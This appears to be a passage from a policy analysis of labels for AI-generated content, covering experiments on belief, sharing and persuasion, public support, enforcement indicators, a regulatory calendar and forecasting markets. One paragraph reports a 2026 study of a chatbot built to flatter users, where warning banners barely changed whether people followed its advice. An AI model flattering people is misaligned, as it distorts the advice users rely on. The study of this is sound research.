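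In two tests with political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels changed how much people thought a human had contributed to a picture, but not whether they thought it was true. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* compared AI labels with fact-checkers' labels and notes written by other users, and found no overall difference in how well they worked. The notes did best on false pictures about immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views.

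### "AI-generated" and "misleading"

An "AI-generated" label describes how a picture was made, while a "misleading" label is a judgement about what the picture would lead people to believe. A picture can warrant one label without the other. A newspaper can use an AI illustration for an accurate article on flood risk, and a genuine photograph of a flood in another country can carry a false caption. Labelling mandates mostly require "AI-generated" labels.

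Wittenberg and colleagues compared several wordings:

| Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 SD |
| "False" | −0.23 SD |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 SD |
| Generated using AI and could mislead people (separate experiment) | −0.34 SD |

The blunter labels seem to work better, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the German experiment, "Misleading" did no better than "AI-generated", but the small print under both labels mentioned AI. That experiment therefore tested adding a warning to an AI label, not replacing the AI label with a warning.

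People also read "AI-generated" as a warning about the claim an image illustrates, even when the claim is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each judged 24 posts, which paired true and false claims with real photographs and AI images in equal numbers. When an AI image accompanied a false claim, people rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But labels also made them reject more of the true claims illustrated with AI images, and believe more of the false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

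A drawback of a general labelling duty is that some readers will trust accurate articles less. European law requires the local newspaper to label its AI picture even if every word of the article is right. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults, found that labelling a text also made people rate it as less accurate and lose some interest in the policy it described.

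Readers distrust labelled content partly because they overestimate what the AI did. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes a 2024 study in which people distrusted labelled headlines when the researchers left "AI-generated" undefined or said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they said that AI had only improved the style. A more precise label could therefore spare honest publishers some distrust, provided people read the longer text.

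In one Chinese experiment, reported by The Debrief, participants read short science posts in the style of the social network Weibo. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. If that result holds up elsewhere, labels on text could do harm, but the other experiments don't show it.

Labelling the wrong picture also does harm. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, one group still relied on the labels they saw, even though the labels were wrong for a third of the posts.

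### The implied-truth effect

If a platform puts warnings on some posts, people may assume that it has checked the rest. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied-truth effect in 2020. They found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people believed the headlines without warnings more. This increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the flagged headlines.

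AI labels appear to have a weaker version of the effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled only three of the six AI images each person saw. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled pictures 1.9 points higher out of 100, about a fifth of the 9.1 points by which the "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of a labelled picture. The increase was clearest for real photographs (2.4 points), where a higher rating is desirable. For unlabelled AI images it was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

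The extra belief in false claims with real photographs supports the same conclusion, and it is more worrying because even perfect labelling wouldn't prevent it. A real photograph of an old flood doesn't need an AI label, even if its caption is false.

Other research finds the opposite, that warnings make people suspicious of everything, but most of it concerns general warnings that deepfakes exist, not labels on particular posts. A general warning probably makes people doubt everything they see, while a label on one post makes them trust that post less and the unlabelled posts around it somewhat more.

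A small calculation shows when partial labelling would backfire. Suppose a label takes 9.1 points off a fake's credibility, and every unlabelled fake gains 1.9 points. If platforms label a share *p* of fakes, the average change is:

−9.1 × *p* + 1.9 × (1 − *p*)

| Share of fakes labelled | Average change in credibility |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 points |
| 17% | 0 |
| 33% | −1.7 points |
| 50% | −3.6 points |

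If platforms labelled less than about 17% of fakes, people would on average believe fakes more than if there were no labels. In the August 2026 audit, platforms labelled about a third of the deepfakes on risky subjects, which is above that threshold but not far above it. The threshold is uncertain because the experiment is compatible with a gain of anywhere from 0.6 to 3.1 points, which would put the threshold between 6% and 25%. The gain might also shrink if labels were rarer.

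The average also doesn't show who benefits. A propagandist who uses an open-weight model that leaves no mark may get the extra credibility on every picture, while the label puts an honest advertiser at a disadvantage. But people also believe real photographs a little more, so they may still get better at telling photographs from AI images, even while they believe unlabelled fakes more.

### Whether people share or engage less

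In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, labels as a group slightly reduced people's stated willingness to share a post, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, but a plain "AI-generated" label had little effect. People share things because they are funny or outrageous as well as true, so doubt alone may not stop them.

Engagement is the only outcome with substantial field data. Carney, Riveros and Tully studied engagement on TikTok after it introduced its AI disclosure policy, and also ran eight experiments. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Posts with an AI disclosure received 7–8% fewer likes, according to *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a summary by the public relations agency Sherlock Communications.

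Carney and colleagues conclude that viewers liked labelled content less often because they felt less connected to the creator, not because they thought the content was worse. They felt less connected partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. So the lost likes mainly give honest creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and are no sign that labels protect people from deception.

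A smaller study, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, but it could easily have missed an effect of 7%. Adena and colleagues offered readers the publication's newsletter, and between 36.5% and 39.3% signed up in every group, whatever the picture or label. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real, but that may be because people who already distrusted the publication were quicker to suspect AI.

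A label's wording can limit the loss of engagement. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* describes two experiments in which 325 and 371 people viewed Instagram profiles whose pictures carried different labels. "AI-generated" reduced engagement more than "AI-enhanced", especially on emotional posts, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. Creators will therefore prefer "AI-enhanced", whether or not it is accurate.

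*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a study of 105 participants, found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent but did not change engagement. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people, varying tone, colour, position and detail. According to the summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the design changed what people took a label to mean. No design in these tests reliably made people doubt fakes without also making them doubt honest content.

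#### Evidence from China

In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 students at a high school in Henan in June 2025, three months before labels became compulsory. A simple label reduced the students' trust in news posts with AI images and their willingness to share them, and a detailed one strongly reduced sharing. On chatbot replies, however, the simple label increased attention and trust. With about 20 students in each group, these results are only suggestive.

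Since September 2025, the official survey has measured internet users' opinions of labels rather than their behaviour. In it, 60% said labels helped them identify AI content. A better test may come from an experiment on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The registered plan for *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* is to assign users at random to five groups, four of which see different AI labels, and measure how they respond to the content.

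### Whether the content still persuades

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made videos in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe and a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The table shows how many then judged the person guilty because of the video:

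| Video | No warning | Warned that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86% | 47% |
| Official, real recording | 90% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88% | 56% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83% | 79% |

When noise hid the official's confession, only 10% judged him guilty because of the video. The warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. In an earlier experiment with the same confession, 54% of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to find him guilty. False warnings on real recordings protected an official who had confessed on camera.

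These groups had only 34 to 60 people each. The characters were also invented, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story in which he was guilty. Spearing and colleagues partly address the problem of small groups with two experiments of 1,250 British adults each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. People who had read a warning still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw the video did. Even a warning combined with the news that the witness had fraud convictions removed only about half the effect. One explanation is that rejecting the accusation leaves open who was driving, so people fall back on the only person named.

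Labels do even less to weaken the effect of arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds.

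This result doesn't necessarily mean that labelling has failed, because the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A video of a confession, by contrast, is worthless as evidence once somebody knows it is fake. But the result is evidence against the view that labels will protect voters from mass-produced political persuasion.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A banner disclosing that it was an AI had no measurable effect, perhaps because people already knew. Blunter banners warning about flattery and its effects made the chatbot seem less objective, but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice.

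### Will voters and legislators keep supporting labels?

Labels are popular. In a 2025 poll of 1,509 American adults, 71% favoured requiring them and 6% were opposed (Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*). An Ipsos poll the same year found that 79% of people across 30 countries wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, according to Sherlock Communications. In a 2026 survey for Meltwater, which sells media monitoring, 86% supported disclosure (Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins*, 2026). In the same survey, 85% wanted more government regulation of AI content, with the lowest support in the United States (Daily Guardian's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*).

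Weak experimental results probably won't change many of these minds, because preventing deception is only one reason to want a label. Many people want to avoid AI content. In YouGov's *What do the public think of AI-written articles*, 72% of Britons said they would be less likely to read an article partly written by AI. A label helps them do so, even if it does nothing to stop a propagandist. Focus groups in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* still favoured labels after discussing how AI images might go unlabelled and real photographs might be labelled by mistake.

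But this support has hardly been tested. Verasight did not mention any drawbacks in its question, such as distrust of accurate articles or labels on real photographs. When California dropped its visible-label requirement in 2026, a state Senate committee recorded no timely opposition, which suggests that few organised groups cared enough to defend it. Creators and advertisers, who lose likes when they disclose AI use, have a much stronger reason to lobby than the average voter.

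Legislators therefore have little to gain from repealing labelling mandates, but they can weaken them with little risk. Critics can draw good arguments from the experiments for milder wording and for exempting honest uses of AI, but hardly any for abolishing hidden marks, which viewers never see. The most likely political change is that mandates survive while the visible label becomes smaller, vaguer or limited to deceptive content. Limiting labels to deceptive content would fit the evidence best, but someone would have to decide what is deceptive, and general labelling duties were designed to avoid that judgement.

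## Indicators that would show the regime working or failing

The ten indicators below cover what companies do and what viewers see as well as laws, because a labelling law can stay in force while its labels shrink and nobody enforces it. The success and failure values are judgements about where each measure should stand on the check date for the legal, practical or effective norm to have a fair chance.

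| Indicator | Who publishes it | Latest value | Success | Failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action under Article 50 of the AI Act | AI Office, national authorities | No known inquiry or fine | A fine or binding commitments from a large provider | No formal inquiry | August 2028 |
| EU countries able to enforce labelling | European Commission | Between 9 and 21 of 27 (June 2026) | 25 or more | Fewer than 20 | August 2027 |
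| Signatories of the Code's provider section | European Commission | 103 (November 2026) | Three of xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe, Runway and ElevenLabs join | Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI leaves | August 2027 |
| Enforcement in California | Attorney general, city and county lawyers | No known case | A suit or settlement over a missing mark or platform notice | None | December 2027 |
| Federal preemption | Congress | No law | State marking duties survive, or a federal duty replaces them | Congress overrides them and puts nothing in their place | January 2029 |
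| G20 countries with a general duty | National gazettes | 6 of 19 | 9 or more | Still 6 | December 2027 |
| AI test files that platforms label visibly | Journalists, academic researchers | 49% (September 2026) | 65% or more | Below 50% | September 2027 |
| Deepfakes on risky subjects that platforms label | Academic researchers | 33% (August 2026) | 50% or more | Below 33% | September 2027 |
| Companies whose detector recognises all their own test files | Indicator and WITNESS | 1 of 13 (August 2026) | 10 of 13 | Fewer than 5 | August 2027 |
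| Leading image generators that drop marks outside the EU | Nobody yet | None known | None of the ten most used | Two or more | December 2027 |

Two of the success values come from arithmetic. If labelling duties spread at the pace of the older rules on data protection, spam and GM food, between seven and eight G20 countries would have one by the end of 2027. Nine would be faster than that pace, and six would mean that the spread had stopped. The effective norm requires the visible share in audits to rise from 49% to 80% by the end of 2028, and a steady rise would bring it to about 63% by September 2027.

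The last row deserves the closest watch, because two companies could defeat the practical norm by switching off their marks abroad.

### Enforcement that concerns labels

The EU has begun to enforce parts of the AI Act other than the labelling rules in Article 50. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September 2026. The test described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also does not concern labels. Headlines about AI Act enforcement will probably become common in 2027, but only those about Article 50 count for the first indicator.

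Safety cases may even delay labelling cases, because an understaffed office will reasonably look at dangerous incidents before unmarked pictures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

EU countries had to designate national authorities by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can start infringement proceedings against any country that did not. According to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine of the 27 countries had designated both kinds of authority that the Act requires as of June 2026. Another twelve had appointed one or announced plans to do so, and six had designated none.

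But a country doesn't need one of the two kinds, the notifying authority, to act against an unlabelled deepfake, because that authority oversees the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. So between nine and 21 countries could enforce labelling in June, and probably well under 21, because some of the twelve had only a bill or an announcement. Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August, four days after the labelling duties began, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

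Designating an authority is also weak evidence that it works. A decision on a complaint would be stronger evidence, as would a request to a publisher for the records that show who reviewed its AI-written articles.

### Tests that outsiders could run

The effect of California's platform duty should be unusually easy to isolate. Researchers could upload the same marked pictures to Instagram and view them from accounts in California and Nevada, before and after 1 January 2027. If notices become more common only in California, the law is probably responsible. If they become more common in both states, Meta has either applied the law everywhere or improved for some other reason, such as its new policy of 2 December. If nothing changes in California, the attorney general would have an obvious case to investigate.

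A similar comparison would show whether a company marks pictures only for Europeans. The researcher would open accounts in Paris and Ohio, give the same generator the same prompt, and check both files for metadata and watermarks. Each account should have a local billing address and phone number, since a company might use these to determine location and a VPN doesn't change them. The test needs several runs, because the app and the model version can also affect whether a file has a mark. Researchers could build on *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, which shared its methods and software so that others could repeat its measurements.

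The August test is a good template for testing detectors. In Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, testers chose companies using traffic estimates from Semrush and Similarweb, which measure web use. The same estimates could help identify the ten most used generators.

Advertising would be worth auditing separately, since advertisers are easier to find and fine than anonymous posters. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) lists the EU, India, China and New York as places where some advertisements must now disclose AI. In Resemble AI's October study, two of 3,379 flagged advertising files disclosed it. If a second study in late 2027 found no improvement, that would suggest businesses weren't taking the rules seriously.

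Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator that labels need repeated testing because a feature a company has launched may still not work. No law in the table funds this testing, and three of the ten indicators depend on a small online publication and a few academics.

### Numbers that rise while labelling gets worse

The share of AI content that gets labelled is a better indicator than the totals platforms and regulators like to publish, which can hardly fall. TikTok has labelled more than three billion items as AI-generated, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), but that could be nearly all of its AI content or very little of it. In audits, TikTok labelled about a third of the AI files in March and 10 of 17 in September.

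A made-up platform shows how totals can mislead. In the second year, AI video becomes cheaper and people post three times as much of it:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that have signed a labelling code | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| AI posts uploaded | 10 million | 30 million | +200% |
| Posts the platform labels | 5 million | 9 million | +80% |
| Unlabelled posts it removes | 0.5 million | 1 million | +100% |
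| Unlabelled posts that stay up | 4.5 million | 20 million | +344% |
| Labelled share of AI posts that stay up | 53% | 31% | −22 points |

The platform could truthfully announce 80% more labels and twice as many removals, even though a viewer would see more than four times as many unlabelled AI posts. The labelled share falls whenever the number of AI posts grows faster than the number of labels, and nobody outside the platform can tell whether this is happening without an estimate of the total number of AI posts.

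Signature counts have a different flaw because they give every signatory equal weight. The Code's provider section grew from 82 signatories in August to 103 in November, but Midjourney and xAI were still missing. Companies can sign that section without running a generator, because the European Commission also opened it to firms that sell marking and detection tools. In the deployers' section, 14 of the 219 signatories are local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media. Google's departure would lower the total by only one, but it would matter more than the arrival of fifty small firms.

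The number of AI market surveillance authorities in the EU may be a misleading indicator of how well labelling rules are enforced. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS explains that the high count relates to duties other than the labelling duties in Article 50.

Removals often depend on where somebody happened to look. In February 2026, YouTube banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money after Indicator reported on their fake courtroom videos. It is unknown how many similar channels went unreported.

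Audited shares are much better, but they come from small samples. The 49% in the table is based on 59 uploads, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points. If the next audit were the same size, the share would have to rise by about 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 59 uploads came from only 17 different files. An audit of several hundred files would be far more useful than another of this size.

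The share also depends on which files are tested. A tester who uses only Google and OpenAI pictures will get a higher share than one who includes Luma's, and a platform could learn to recognise the tools that auditors favour. Test files also come straight from the generator, so a high share is weak evidence of how platforms handle deceptive posts that have lost their marks. The indicator for deepfakes on risky subjects is meant to cover this gap. If it stagnated while the share for test files reached 80%, the effective norm could be met on paper while most harmful fakes remained unlabelled.

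### The calendar to 2030

Laws fix some of these dates exactly. Others depend on when a parliament's or president's term ends, so an early election would change them.

| Date | Event | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms in California must show provenance data, and model-hosting sites may not knowingly offer systems without marks | California's AB 853 |
| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends, and the FRONTIER Act lapses if it hasn't passed | US Constitution |
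| 22 January 2027 at the earliest | South Korea can begin to collect fines | Grace period of at least a year |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories' detection tools must work together | EU Code of Practice |
| April 2027 | French presidential election | President's term ends in May |
| 1 January 2028 | New cameras and phones sold in California must offer to record a photograph's origin | California's AB 853 |
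| April 2028 | South Korean parliamentary election | Four-year term |
| 2 August 2028 | The Commission must report on whether to change the list of systems under Article 50 | Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | Federal law |
| 31 December 2028 | First judging date for the three norms | |
| By June 2029 | Indian general election | Five-year term |
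| June 2029 | European Parliament election | Five-year term |
| 2 August 2029 | The Commission must report on the AI Act as a whole | Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
| By August 2029 | British general election | Five-year limit on a parliament |
| 6 October 2030 | Brazilian general election | Brazilian constitution |
| 31 December 2030 | Second judging date | |

None of the 13 G20 countries without a general labelling duty is known to have set a start date for one, so the calendar lists none. The EU left two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its labelling duties. A parliament that gave companies the same time would have to finish its law by the end of this month for it to count on the first judging date, in 2028. India gave companies ten days, so a government that moved as quickly could still act in late 2028.

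There is no date for a European technical standard on marking. The August 2028 review is the EU's first scheduled occasion to extend Article 50. Any amendment would then need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, so it is very unlikely to take effect before 2029.

Elections will be a hard test of labelling, because fakes spread fast and a fine a year later comes too late to help voters. France will hold the first presidential election in a large EU country since the duty to label deepfakes began. Auditors there will have to distinguish campaign consultants, who must label deepfakes, from private supporters, who are exempt. A large number of unlabelled deepfakes would therefore show that viewers lacked labels, but not that anyone had broken the law.

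The American election falls eight weeks before the first judging date. An audit that autumn could settle what the norm is in practice, if it also covered users in other countries.

### What forecasters have published

Forecasters have paid more attention to preemption than to labels. Many of the published questions are on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, and most attracted few traders. Three of them concern federal limits on state AI laws:

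- Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* (2025) fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026, when it had 13 traders. A law counts if it expressly overrides even some kinds of state AI regulation, or penalises states for having them. An executive order doesn't count.
- Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025) asks about any time before 2030 and stood at 34% in December 2025, with five traders. The moratorium must extend to state rules on liability and catastrophic risk. Tying more than $10 billion of federal funding to a state's restraint would count, and a court ruling that state AI regulation is broadly unconstitutional could too.
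- Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028* concerns California's law on the most advanced models. It stood at 50% with a single trader, which is hardly a forecast.

These percentages don't measure the chance that California loses its labelling law. The FRONTIER Act would resolve the first question as yes, although it appears not to affect labelling. The second could also resolve as yes without affecting deepfake laws, because its author says that the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have counted, and amendments to that proposal exempted such laws. The Senate defeated the moratorium in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The prices above also predate the June draft, the narrower July bill and the Democrats' victory in the midterms, so they probably overstate the chance of a broad override.

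Experts have also doubted that preemption would succeed. LawAI, a legal research group, thought before the midterms that Congress would most likely pass nothing, because it was polarised and a deal would have to satisfy both the industry and its critics. The annual State of AI report predicted that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. The order he signed did not ban them. It exempts state laws on child safety, data centre permits and government procurement, but not those on labelling.

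Manifold's market *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* stood at 63% in May 2026. It covers formal action in 2026 against a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a publicly announced request for information counts. The Commission's September letters may therefore have met the market's criteria, though they had nothing to do with labels.

Two other sets of forecasting questions concern AI regulation but aren't relevant to labelling. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which stood at 26% in May 2026, counts only requirements meant to prevent material harm from an AI system's general capabilities or potential for misuse, so a labelling law would probably not qualify. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) was about whether judges would block any part of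 California's frontier AI law, not its labelling law.

The few questions about labels themselves have mostly passed their deadlines:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US government adopt a mandatory labelling system by 2025? | 25% in January 2025, five traders | No |
| Will it require labels on AI media on major social platforms by 2026? | 40% in January 2025 | No federal duty |
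| Will five named AI companies let users check whether their AI made something, before July 2024? | 58 forecasters | No for all five |
| Will a platform announce labels for AI-written text by June 2024? | 10% | No |
| Will at least one of four big social media companies ban AI content or enforce clear labels by the end of 2026? | 96% in April 2026, six traders | Open |

Manifold's *Will the US government adopt a mandatory labeling system for AI-generated content* quoted a promise from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI but didn't define a "mandatory labeling system", so traders had to guess what would count. Metaculus' *Will these AI labs launch a mechanism to enable users to understand* covered Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about AI-written text and would have counted a policy limited to some users or regions, but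 its forecasters rightly thought even that unlikely.

Manifold's open question *Will AI-generated content be banned or clearly labeled* resolves to no if labels are optional or companies rarely enforce them. One company's policy could settle it, so the market's 96% probability does not show how much AI content carries a label.

There appears to be no published forecast of a fine under Article 50, the number of countries with a labelling duty, a court challenge to California's labelling law, or the share of AI output that audits find labelled. The four expired questions are a weak guide to any of these. The answer to all four was no, but two had deadlines in mid-2024, when companies were bound only by their own promises, more than a year before China's rules took effect.
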